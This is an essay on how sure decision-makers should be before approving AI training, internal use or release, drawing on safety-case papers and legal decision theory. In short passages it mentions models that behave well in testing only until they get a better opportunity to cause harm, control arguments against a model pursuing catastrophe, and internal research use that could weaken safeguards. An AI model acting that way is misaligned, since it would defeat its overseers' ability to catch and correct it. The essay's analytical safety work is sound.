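# Standards of proof for AI safety cases, from training to public release

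## What a safety case is and what it means to prove one

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil rigs. Since 2024, researchers, companies and government institutes have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Usually the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator, approves or refuses the next step. However good the case is, the decision-maker must still decide how sure to be before accepting the argument, and who should lose out if the doubts never go away.

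### Claim, argument, evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example safety case for an imaginary language model open to anyone with a free online account. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks a set of specific dangerous abilities, called "red lines". The evidence includes test results for those abilities, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system do harm in order to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much more capable the model could become after release.

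The case also needs a scope, the conditions under which it holds. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and add-on software, plus some further training. Once the model improves beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and her co-authors offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim it was good enough, even for near-term systems.

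Unlike a collection of test results, a safety case includes an argument for why the evidence shows that the system is safe. A developer can pass every test on a list without explaining why passing them makes the system safe. Similarly, a company that shows it followed its own safety policy still has to explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set the goals and left operators to show how they had met them, on the theory that operators understood a fast-changing technology better than regulators could. Other British industries followed, mostly after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell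 Tower fire of 2017. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Two 2024 papers, the Buhl paper and *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, did the most to bring safety cases into frontier AI. Much later work uses the categories of argument set out in *Safety Cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces what followed. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme and built templates on Clymer's categories. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and the International AI Safety Report drew its definition of a safety case from both 2024 papers.

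Feakins and his co-authors criticize the AI literature for focusing mostly on whether a finished model is safe to release. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from its design until it is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the process, not merely because it passed its flight tests. The criticism seems largely fair to Clymer's paper, which concentrates on deployment and mentions training as a possible extension. It is less fair to Buhl's, which says developers should start building the case during training, although its main example is also deployment.

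### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by comparing them to reasons for believing that a diamond with a robber nearby will still be there tomorrow.

In an *inability* argument, the developer argues that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. To support this, a red team works out how the system or its users might cause one, then designs harmless stand-in tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The developer trains the model further on those tasks, using human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. The red team won't think of every way to cause a catastrophe, so the developer needs to show that the model fails by a comfortable margin.

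In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the system might do great harm if left to itself, and argues that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent that harm. The red team assumes that the model and some of its users are pursuing their best plan for causing a catastrophe, and checks whether the restrictions hold.

A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system reliably won't cause a catastrophe, even though it could. Good behaviour in testing is the obvious evidence, but it is incomplete because real use differs from the test, a rare input can trigger behaviour that no tester saw, and a system might be behaving well only until it gets a better opportunity to cause harm.

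Finally, the head of the security company might assure us that the diamond is safe. In a *deference* argument, an AI adviser judges the system safe, and the human decision-makers accept its judgment because they have reason to think it at least as reliable as their own. This still requires a trustworthiness argument to show that the adviser deserves their deference.

Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to work through these arguments in roughly that order as systems become more powerful. They reasoned that an AI that could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities that an inability argument has to rule out. That progression makes safety harder to prove. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but found no well-established methods for supporting the other kinds. Developers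 therefore have to switch to less tested evidence at about the point where a mistake would do more harm.

### The risk claimed and the confidence in the claim

Suppose a developer reports being 95% sure that its model has under a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The claim, "under 1 in 10,000 a year", describes how dangerous the model is, and the 95% is the developer's confidence that the claim is true.

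These two probabilities are easy to confuse because both concern safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them with the example of a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% describes the forecaster's method, and it would still do so if the forecast itself were a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain.

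A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Take the developer's 95% at face value and ask about the other 5%, in which the claim is false and the true risk is something worse than 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows how much worse. If it were 1 in 100, the overall yearly risk would be at most

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700. That is nearly six times the headline figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. (The 1 in 100 is invented for the illustration.)

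A developer can also trade one number against the other. Barrett and his co-authors contrast a flat claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a weaker claim that the chance of losses above some amount stays under some percentage. Confidence in the weaker claim can be higher even though the system hasn't changed. A reviewer offered "99% confidence" therefore needs to ask which claim it applies to.

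Most published examples put a number on the safety claim. Clymer's paper mentions 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the chance of catastrophe during a deployment. Buhl's sketch uses one in ten million per year. For a one-year deployment, these limits differ by a factor of 10,000, though the two papers don't define the harm in quite the same way. Neither limit specifies how convincing the evidence must be that a system is within it, which is the *standard of proof*. Expressed as a number, this standard is the *required probability*, the minimum probability that the safety claim is true needed to justify approval. Buhl and her co-authors want developers to report their confidence separately, but they give no figure for how high it must be, and they list agreeing on that threshold as an unsolved problem.

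### Who loses if nobody can tell

Even when the claim and the required probability are fixed, the evidence may not settle the matter. Courts often face this problem, and in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) the U.S. Supreme Court divided the "burden of proof" into two parts. The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward evidence on a question. The party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence remains closely balanced.

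According to *What is burden of proof?*, a reference page by the New York Courts' librarians, a party can meet a burden of production with only enough evidence that a judge or jury could rationally find in its favour. Persuading them is a separate burden, called the burden of persuasion. In AI, the two burdens could fall on different parties. A law might require a developer to hand over all its test results but leave a regulator to show that the model is too dangerous to release.

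The history of the *Schaffer* case shows how much can turn on this. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the schooling that their district had offered him. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then said the burden belonged to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court finally put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for a change.)

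The Court remarked that very few cases of this kind end in a true tie. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the burden of proof therefore rarely matters, because it changes the outcome only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. Under a higher standard, it matters more often. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's safety claim is 80% likely to be true, and the standard is 95%. If the developer has to prove the claim, the developer fails and the model is not approved. If an objector has to prove the claim false to the same 95%, the objector fails and the model goes ahead. At 95%, the burden decides every case in which the reviewer's belief lies between 5% and 95%, which for a new AI system could be most of them.

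In a safety case, as Buhl and her co-authors describe the method, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe. This puts the burden of persuasion on the developer.

### The three legal standards

American courts mostly use three standards of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). The lowest, *preponderance of the evidence*, means more likely than not. It applies to ordinary disputes over money, where the two sides share the risk of error about equally, and the Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that it remains the default in civil cases. The middle standard, *clear and convincing evidence*, applies when more than money is at stake, such as in accusations of fraud or attempts to strip someone of citizenship. The highest, proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*, applies in criminal cases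 because society has chosen to bear nearly all the risk of error itself rather than place it on the defendant. The choice of standard depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and the same reasoning can produce a required probability for AI.

Only the lowest standard has an obvious number, anything over 50%. People often put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at around 90% or higher, but courts usually don't set a number. The Court admitted in *Addington* that it had no direct studies of how jurors understand the three phrases, and it suspected that they understood the middle one least. This uncertainty is a fair reason for AI decision-makers to state a number where they can.

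*Addington* is closer to an AI safety decision than most court cases are, because it partly depended on a prediction. Texas wanted to commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he disputed that he was likely to be dangerous. His lawyers asked for the criminal standard of proof. The Court refused, partly because psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet that standard, and settled on clear and convincing evidence. Someone setting a standard for AI faces the same difficulty, because a standard that no available evidence could meet amounts to a ban. A ban might be right for a sufficiently dangerous system, but whoever sets such a standard should know that they are choosing a ban.

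### Four decision points

A developer faces these questions at four decision points. At each one, someone has to approve or refuse the next step, or make a finding that governs it.

At a *training run*, the decision is whether to start or continue training a model. Before the run starts, there is no finished model to test, so the safety case has to rely on forecasts and on what the developer knows about earlier systems.

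*Internal deployment* is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without a public release. The decision is what the model may do inside the company and what access it gets. Clymer and his co-authors give the example of using a powerful model to automate AI research, and they also count moving a model to a less secure test environment as internal deployment.

*External release* gives outsiders access to the model. The decision covers who gets access and in what form, such as through a service the developer runs or as downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The form matters because the developer can watch for new dangers and withdraw the model only while it keeps the weights secure.

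The remaining decision is whether the model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or stronger arguments. Developers may face this decision during training, during internal use, or just before release. Showing to a stated standard that a model has not crossed the threshold is called *ruling out*. A threshold is only a proxy for risk, so staying below it is evidence of safety only if whoever set it can explain why models below it are safe enough.

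## Setting the required probability from the costs of error

Courts choose a standard of proof by comparing how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For a safety case, the mistakes are wrongful approval, when the safety claim is false, and wrongful refusal, when it is true. Demanding stronger evidence reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Comparing the harm from each mistake gives, with some short algebra, the required probability that the safety claim is true.

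### The rule

Call the cost of wrongful approval A and the cost of wrongful refusal R. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the safety claim is true. If the decision-maker approves, there is a 1 − p chance that the claim is false, so the expected cost of approving is (1 − p) × A. If they refuse, there is a chance p that they have turned down a safe system, so the expected cost of refusing is p × R. Approving is the cheaper choice when

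(1 − p) × A < p × R.

Moving the p terms to one side gives A < p × (A + R), and therefore

p > A / (A + R).

The right-hand side is the required probability. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. If wrongful approval is ten times as bad as wrongful refusal, the required probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

The required probability depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so high stakes alone don't justify a high standard of proof for AI, though people often argue that they do. Kaplow (2012) makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*. A high standard there is usually defended on the grounds that a conviction is so serious, but letting a dangerous criminal go is serious too, and multiplying both costs by the same factor doesn't change the required probability. An AI system that might cure diseases or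 cause disasters has a large A and a large R, so anyone who wants a standard well above 50% has to argue that A is much larger than R.

Each cost is measured against the correct decision for the same system. A is how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to refuse it, and R is how much worse it is to refuse a safe system than to approve it. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) reviews a decades-long dispute among legal scholars about what happens when costs aren't defined this way. The early version of the rule compared a false conviction directly with a false acquittal. In 1971, the law professor Laurence Tribe objected that a trial has four possible outcomes, and that the two correct ones also have values.

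Jellema gives an example from Erik Lillquist, who scored a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at +1, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. A false conviction is then 10 points worse than the correct acquittal it replaces, and a false acquittal is 2 points worse than the correct conviction it replaces, so the standard is 10/12, or 83%. Comparing only the scores for the two errors would give a ratio of ten to one and a standard of 91%. Other reasonable-looking sets of scores produce standards from 55% to 95%, even though they all score a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Defining A and R as differences makes the formula correct, but it doesn't make A and R easier to estimate.

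### How the rule entered the law

The legal scholar John Kaplan set out the argument in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. As Koppl (2018) summarizes it in *Comment on Laudan*, a jury should convict only when the expected cost of acquitting exceeds the expected benefit. This is the rule above, with "convict" in place of "approve". The familiar 91% comes from combining this rule with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, if the maxim is taken to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal.

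Two years later, a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) cited Kaplan's article. A New York judge had found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a pocketbook. State law required no more than that, and the judge acknowledged that the proof might not have met the criminal standard. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Court reversed, holding that a child charged with a crime is entitled to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as an adult is.

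Justice Harlan agreed and wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. He reasoned that a court can't be certain what happened, so it acts on a belief about what probably happened, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. Lowering the standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones. He concluded that the standard should reflect how much harm society thinks each mistake does. In *Addington v. Texas*, a 1979 case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Harlan on the purpose of a standard of proof and added that the standard divides the risk of error between the two sides.

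The Court adopted this reasoning but has never endorsed Blackstone's ten to one or any other ratio. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, list English writers before and after Blackstone who preferred five to one, twenty to one and ninety-nine to one. Those ratios give standards of 83%, 95% and 99%.

Schauer and Zeckhauser are more interested in decisions outside the courtroom, where people tend to apply the criminal standard even when the reasons for it are absent. They imagine a school that thinks there is a 6% chance that an applicant for a teaching job sexually harasses students. The school has several other applicants and can turn this one down privately. Hiring a harasser would be far worse than rejecting an innocent teacher, whereas in a criminal trial a false conviction is the worse error, so a 6% chance of guilt is enough to turn the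 applicant down. The same reasoning applies when someone objects that nobody has proved an AI model dangerous. If wrongly approving a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, approval requires a 95% probability that the safety claim is true, and a 6% chance that the claim is false is enough to refuse.

R is small in this example because there are other applicants. A school with only one candidate and a class without a teacher would lose more by refusing. For an AI system, R likewise depends on what people would use instead, and on whether refusal means abandoning the system or testing it for another two months.

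### A drug that may cause birth defects

Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, shows how to put actual costs into the rule. A woman takes an anti-nausea drug during pregnancy, and her child is born without arms. She sues the manufacturer for $1 million. Both sides accept that figure for the damage but disagree about whether the drug caused it.

If the court wrongly rejects the claim, the woman loses $1 million, and if it wrongly accepts the claim, the company does. The two mistakes seem equally bad if we consider only the parties, which is the usual argument for a 50% standard in civil cases. Page thinks this argument leaves out most of what is at stake, because the ruling will also influence whether companies sell similar drugs in future. The costs that matter are therefore the costs to society of having such drugs or going without them.

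In his example, if the drug does cause birth defects, it will injure 1,000 children at $1 million each, for a total harm of $1 billion. 10 million women each get nausea relief worth $30 more than they pay for the drug, for a total benefit of $300 million. If p is now the probability that the drug causes birth defects, the expected harm of selling it is p × $1 billion. That exceeds the benefit when p is more than 0.3, so the court should find the company liable above that probability. A regulator deciding whether to ban the drug could use the same calculation.

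The A/(A + R) rule gives the same answer if the costs are calculated correctly. R is the cost of wrongly taking a safe drug off the market, which is $300 million. A is the net cost of wrongly leaving a harmful drug on the market, which is $1 billion of harm minus the $300 million value of the women's relief from nausea, or $700 million. The required probability that the drug is safe is therefore 700/1,000, or 70%. Using the full $1 billion for A, without subtracting the benefit, would give 77%, which is too strict.

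Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, the court puts the probability that the drug is harmful at 45%. The company would win under a more-likely-than-not test, but it loses under Page's rule because 45% is above the 30% threshold.

Page concludes more broadly that the standard of proof has to vary with the hazard. The 30% figure applies only to products with the same ratio of possible harm to benefit. If the same drug relieved only $30 million worth of nausea, the court should act on a 3% chance of harm. If it treated something much worse and its benefit came to $900 million, the court should wait for a 90% chance. If the benefit is larger than the harm, the drug should stay on sale even if everyone knows it causes birth defects. The two mistakes are equally bad only when the harm is exactly twice the benefit, which Page regards as exceptional.

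For AI, this is an argument against one required probability for every model and use. A coding assistant and a system that designs proteins may need different standards even if their safety cases have similar evidence.

### When the safety claim is about a risk

In the drug example, the claim is simple because the drug either causes birth defects or doesn't. A is harder to define when a safety case claims that a risk is below some limit, because if that claim is false, the risk is higher than claimed but catastrophe still isn't certain.

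The developer in the earlier example claims a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. Suppose the chance is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a year's use of the system does good. All of these numbers are invented. If the benefit of a year's use is 1 unit, the expected harm is 0.1 units when the claim is true, so refusing the system would forgo a net gain of 0.9 units (R). When the claim is false, the expected harm is 10 units, so approving the system would produce a net loss of 9 units (A). A is ten times R, so the required probability is 91%.

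If a catastrophe causes 5,000 units of harm, R falls to 0.5 and A rises to 49, so the required probability is 99%. At 10,000 units, the expected harm equals the benefit even if the developer is right about the risk. Approval would then not be worthwhile at any level of confidence in the claim, and the developer would have to show that the risk was lower than claimed. A decision-maker therefore can't sensibly choose a required probability without knowing the exact safety claim.

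Page noticed a related trap. A court might try to save the more-likely-than-not test by asking whether the probability of harm is more likely than not to be under the limit. This sounds reasonable, and it often gives the right answer, but it goes wrong when there is a small chance of a much higher risk. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 5%. The risk is probably under the limit. The average, though, is

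0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%,

which is about twice the limit, and expected cost depends on the average. The error tends to run towards leniency when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit. In those cases the limit is close to zero, and since a probability can't fall below zero, most of the uncertainty lies on the high side. That describes most of the catastrophic risks that AI safety cases deal with. Page was willing to tolerate the simpler test in court because it is easier to apply, but this seems a poor trade for a decision about catastrophe.

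### The rule does not fix the ratio of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% standard of proof can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, including one with more false convictions. The ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them apart from the innocent. Blackstone's maxim is easy to read as a target of ten guilty people going free for each innocent person convicted, and many lawyers have mistakenly assumed that a 91% standard would produce that ratio.

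The same standard can lead to different numbers of wrongful approvals and refusals, depending on how likely the safety claims are to be true. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 AI models under a 91% standard and always judges probabilities accurately. If every safety claim is 95% likely to be true, the regulator approves all 100 models and expects five wrongful approvals and no wrongful refusals. If every claim is 80% likely to be true, the regulator refuses all 100 and expects 80 wrongful refusals and no wrongful approvals.

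A lopsided record of errors therefore doesn't prove that a standard is wrong. Page gives an example with 1,000 drug cases, all with the same ratio of harm to benefit as before. The evidence suggests a 10% chance that the drug is harmful in 300 cases, a 40% chance in 500, and an 80% chance in 200. With a threshold of 30%, the court acts against the 700 drugs in the last two groups. It can expect to condemn 340 harmless drugs and let through 30 harmful ones.

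If the court waited until harm was more likely than not, it would make fewer mistakes, but their total cost would be higher. It would act only on the 200 strongest cases, condemning 40 harmless drugs and letting through 230 harmful ones, which makes 270 mistakes instead of 370. At $300 million for each drug wrongly condemned and $700 million for each one wrongly let through, the 270 mistakes would cost $173 billion, compared with $123 billion for the 370.

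DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are fine and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors. This seems right, and it will matter if regulators start publishing their decisions on AI models. Developers could then point to many refused models that turned out to be safe, even though a good standard might produce that many mistaken refusals.

The mix of cases does matter when the decision-maker has to choose from a few fixed standards. Vars (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, looks at disputes over whether someone was mentally fit to make a will. American courts decide these using either a preponderance standard (just over 50%) or clear and convincing evidence (which he puts at 75%, the average answer in a survey of 170 federal judges). With his estimates of the costs, the formula gives an ideal standard of around 69%, which falls between the two.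 To choose between them, a court would need to know how many cases fall between 50% and 75%, and where in that range they fall, because only those cases would be decided differently. A company whose safety policy offered only "more likely than not" and "near certain" would have the same problem, which it could avoid by stating the standard as a number.

### What people do when they know the standard

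Developers know that a review is coming and act accordingly, but the rule treats the system and the evidence as given. Kaplow argues that this anticipation changes the purpose of a standard of proof. In his analysis, courts punish harmful acts mainly to deter people from committing them, but every mistaken punishment also discourages some useful behaviour, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued. The best standard balances deterring harmful acts against discouraging useful ones. Kaplow finds that it depends on almost none of the factors that lawyers cite in defence of the traditional standards. In plausible conditions, a stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of false convictions.

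For approval decisions, this damages the rule less than it might seem. Kaplow himself compares the law with medicine, where a doctor weighs the benefit of surgery to patients who need it against the harm to those who don't, and nobody would operate simply because the diagnosis was 51% likely. He says the comparison is fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, but works much less well where the law's purpose is to influence what people do beforehand. Approving or refusing an AI system is a decision about future conduct, so weighing A against R is a good place to start. A law that fined developers for past harm would need his fuller analysis.

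Even so, an approval standard that everyone knows in advance will change behaviour. A developer who expects to need 95% may design a safer system from the outset, or may drop a useful project because the evidence would cost too much. In his study of wills, Vars points out that people also bring more evidence when they need more to win, and that they have the strongest incentive to do so when they are close to the threshold. If a developer at 90% responds to a refusal by running more tests and coming back at 96%, the refusal has caused a delay and some extra testing. If the developer gives up, the whole value of the system is lost. Anyone estimating R has to guess which of these will happen.

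### When nobody agrees on the costs

Everything so far assumes somebody can put a figure on A/R. The evidence from other fields is discouraging. Jellema describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which respondents compared how bad it is to restrain a patient who doesn't need it with how bad it is to fail to restrain one who does. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under the formula, staff should be over 99% sure before using restraints if the patients are right, but only 12.5% sure if the doctors are. In another study, judges setting a standard for short-term commitment to hospital gave figures from 1% to 56%.

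People in these surveys compared harms they could picture and, in some cases, had experienced. For the most capable AI systems, A may include human extinction, and estimates of R range from a slightly later product launch to years of lost medical progress. Estimates of the ratio could easily differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Wrongful approval is worse by a factor of | Required probability | Largest acceptable chance that the claim is false |
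|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |

Raising the ratio from 10 to 10,000 increases the required probability by only nine percentage points, but it cuts the acceptable chance of being wrong by a factor of about 900. The required probability therefore understates the disagreement, and the last column is a better guide to how much harder the developer's job becomes.

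Treating extinction as enormously but finitely bad lets the formula compare the risks of approving a system with the risks of refusing it. If extinction is instead treated as infinitely bad, the required probability is 100%, which no evidence can meet, so the rule bans everything that carries any chance of extinction. But refusing a system might also carry a small chance of extinction, for example if the system would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. Both errors would then be infinitely bad, and the formula would give no required probability.

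How much worse it is to wrongly accept a system than to wrongly refuse it depends on both how bad extinction would be and how likely it is if the safety claim is false. Suppose two people agree that extinction would be a million times as bad as wrongly refusing a system. One thinks a false safety claim would bring a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, perhaps because the system is very capable and nobody could shut it down. The other thinks the chance would be 1 in 100,000, because other safeguards would probably catch the problem. Counting only the extinction risk, the first person's ratio is 10,000 and the second's is 10. They are at opposite ends of the range although they have the same values, and evidence about the other safeguards could bring them closer together.

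Where values do differ, Jellema suggests working back and forth between the costs of error and the standard they imply. He tries this on an imaginary law for detaining violent offenders who might offend again. His first estimates imply that the state could detain someone on a 10% chance of another violent crime, which strikes him as far too low. He decides that he overstated how much worse it is to free a dangerous person than to detain a harmless one, and his revised estimates give a standard of about 50%. There is some truth in the objection that he adjusted the inputs until he got the answer he wanted, and an AI company under commercial pressure could do the same out of self-interest. But the method requires him to state his assumptions, so other people can challenge them, which is harder to do when someone just announces a standard.

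The rule is also useful in reverse. A board that approves a system when it is 95% sure of the safety claim is acting as if wrongful approval were at most 19 times as bad as wrongful refusal. If the board members also say that a failure could kill millions of people, they should explain why the ratio isn't higher. They may have a good reason, such as evidence that a false claim would rarely lead to such a failure.

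Reviewers often don't need to agree on the exact ratio. If one reviewer's ratio is 10 and another's is 10,000, the first requires a probability of at least 91% and the second at least 99.99%, so both will reject a safety case that is 85% likely to be right. Their decisions can differ only for cases between those thresholds. That may still be a lot of cases for frontier AI, and probabilities near the top of the range mean little because they are so hard to check. Checking whether a reviewer who says "99.99%" is wrong only one time in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of past judgments, and AI safety cases have existed only since 2024.

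At a ratio of 10,000, a developer may do better to reduce A than to look for more evidence. It could give the system to fewer people, limit what the system can reach, or make sure it can withdraw the system quickly. If such restrictions made a false safety claim a hundred times less harmful and left R unchanged, the required probability would drop from 99.99% to about 99%, which is still demanding but allows about a hundred times as much doubt.

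## Why the standard changes from one stage to the next

A developer usually makes several decisions about a model in sequence: whether to train it, what its staff may do with it, and whether outsiders get access and in what form. Taking one step can show whether the next is safe, but it can also make stopping harder. The A/(A + R) rule leaves out both effects because it treats each approval as if nothing came after it.

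### Two more terms

Let V be the value of what the decision-maker learns by going ahead, and let K be the extra loss that going ahead adds to a later refusal. Both are averages over what might happen, measured in the same units as A and R, the losses from wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. If there is a 5% chance of having to scrap a project next year, and scrapping it would waste 10 units, that adds 0.5 to K.

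To keep the algebra short, assume that going ahead brings V and K whether or not the safety claim is true. The expected cost of approving is then (1 − p) × A + K − V, and the expected cost of refusing is still p × R. Approving is cheaper when

(1 − p) × A + K − V < p × R,

and solving for p gives

p > (A + K − V) / (A + R).

If V and K are both zero, this is the old rule. The required probability is lower when there is more to learn and higher when it will be harder to stop later.

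The size of the effect is easier to see in the acceptable chance that the claim is false, which is one minus the required probability, or (R + V − K)/(A + R). If R is 1 and K is 0, raising V from 0 to 0.5 increases this chance by 50%, whatever the value of A. If R is 1 and K exceeds V by 1, the chance falls to zero, and no evidence would be good enough to go ahead.

V is easy to exaggerate. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, treats legal proceedings as a series of points at which somebody either ends the case or pays to continue it and learn more. His article is mainly about lawsuits, but he also considers licences, merger approvals and drug authorizations, which decide what people may do in future. In those cases, he points out, further investigation matters only if it changes the decision. A developer who wants to put a model into internal use "to learn about it" should therefore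 be able to name a later decision that the findings could change. If nothing the staff discover will move the release date, V is zero. V also excludes anything the developer could learn just as well by testing the model in isolation for another month.

### An illustrative set of standards

The costs in this table are invented. R is 1 throughout, and V and K are zero.

| Step (illustrative) | Cost of wrongful approval, A | Required probability | Largest acceptable chance that the claim is false |
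|---|---|---|---|
| Contained training | 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| Ordinary internal use | 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| Release through a controlled service | 199 | 99.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Downloadable weights | 1,999 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |

In contained training, the model stays on isolated computers and does nothing except train and take tests, so a false safety claim has few ways to do damage. Internal use connects the model to the company's staff, code and data. A public service exposes it to far more people, some of them malicious, but the developer can still watch what they do and switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do neither. That is why A is ten times as large in the last row as in the one above it. (Since A already includes the harm that continues because nobody can recall the weights, adding it to K as well would count it twice.)

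The safety claim also changes from stage to stage. A developer might be 99.9% sure that training a model is safe but, on the same evidence, only 95% sure that publishing its weights is safe. It would then easily meet the standard for training but fall far short of the one for publishing the weights.

Holding R at 1 assumes that wrongful refusal does equal harm at every step, which is probably false. Refusing to train a model gives up everything it might have done later. If that raised R to 3 in the first row, the required probability would fall from 90% to 75%. Refusing to publish the weights of a model that people can already use through a service gives up much less. With R at 0.1 in the last row, the required probability would be 99.995%.

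The standards in the table rise in the order a developer would normally reach each step, but this depends on how the company uses the model internally. Suppose the developer wants the model to do automated AI research, designing and running experiments and writing much of the code for its successors. The model would need wide access to the company's computers, and people would check only some of its work. A flaw could spread to later models or weaken the safeguards that the company relies on to catch flaws. If A is 999 for this use, the required probability is 99.9%. The acceptable chance of a false claim is then 1 in 1,000, one-fifth of the 1 in 200 allowed for release through the controlled service, even though the internal use comes first.

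So a company that has shown its model is safe enough to sell hasn't necessarily shown that it is safe enough to run the company's research. Any value of A above 199, not just 999, would reverse the usual order. Someone who believes human reviewers would catch nearly every serious problem might choose a lower value and keep the usual order. The company could test that belief by planting problems in the model's work and counting how many the reviewers find.

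Now return to ordinary internal use and put something in for V. Suppose the developer hopes to release the model through its service later and is 99.5% sure that this would be safe, which only just meets the standard in the table. The remaining 0.5% chance of a wrongful release, at a cost of 199, is an expected loss of about 1. If a few months of internal use would expose half of all dangerous flaws without raising false alarms, it would save half of that loss, so V is about 0.5. The required probability for ordinary internal use falls from 99% to

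(99 − 0.5) / (99 + 1) = 98.5%.

Even perfect information wouldn't lower the standard much further. The developer can avoid a wrongful release by withholding the model, which loses at most R, so information about that one decision can't be worth more than R. With R at 1 for both steps, V stays below 1, and the acceptable doubt about internal use can at most double, from 1% to 2%. Lessons that improve decisions about many later models could be worth more, but a developer that argues for deploying a doubtful model to learn from it needs to show that the lessons would improve decisions well beyond the next release.

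### Whether the bar should rise as a case goes on

Lawyers generally assume that the standard of proof should change from one stage to the next. In an American civil case, a claim must first be plausible, then survive summary judgment, and finally succeed at trial. At summary judgment, a judge can end the case without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing to decide. Most people expect the standard to rise at each stage. Kaplow argues that the best arrangement could have it either rise or fall.

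His argument for a rising bar is that a decision-maker who already knows a lot has less to gain from finding out more. In the formula, V shrinks from stage to stage, so the required probability increases even if A stays the same. The effect is stronger if the cheapest and most informative investigations come first, as he thinks they generally should. For an AI developer, that would mean testing a model for dangerous abilities on an isolated computer before connecting it to anything.

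Money already spent has the opposite effect. By the end of a trial, no decision can recover the cost of holding it, so it could make sense to demand stronger evidence to start a trial than to win one. Kaplow admits this may sound jarring. He found only one earlier writer who had raised a version of the point, and that writer immediately dismissed it as obviously wrong without explaining why.

Rejection rates also may not show which stage is stricter, because the later stage gets a different mix of cases. A first review that receives many hopeless cases may reject a larger share than a much more demanding second review. In his earlier work on the burden of proof, Kaplow showed that the strength of evidence needed to prohibit an activity depends partly on what share of the activities under review are harmful. Likewise, the evidence needed to block a model that has passed an earlier review depends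 partly on what share of such models are harmful.

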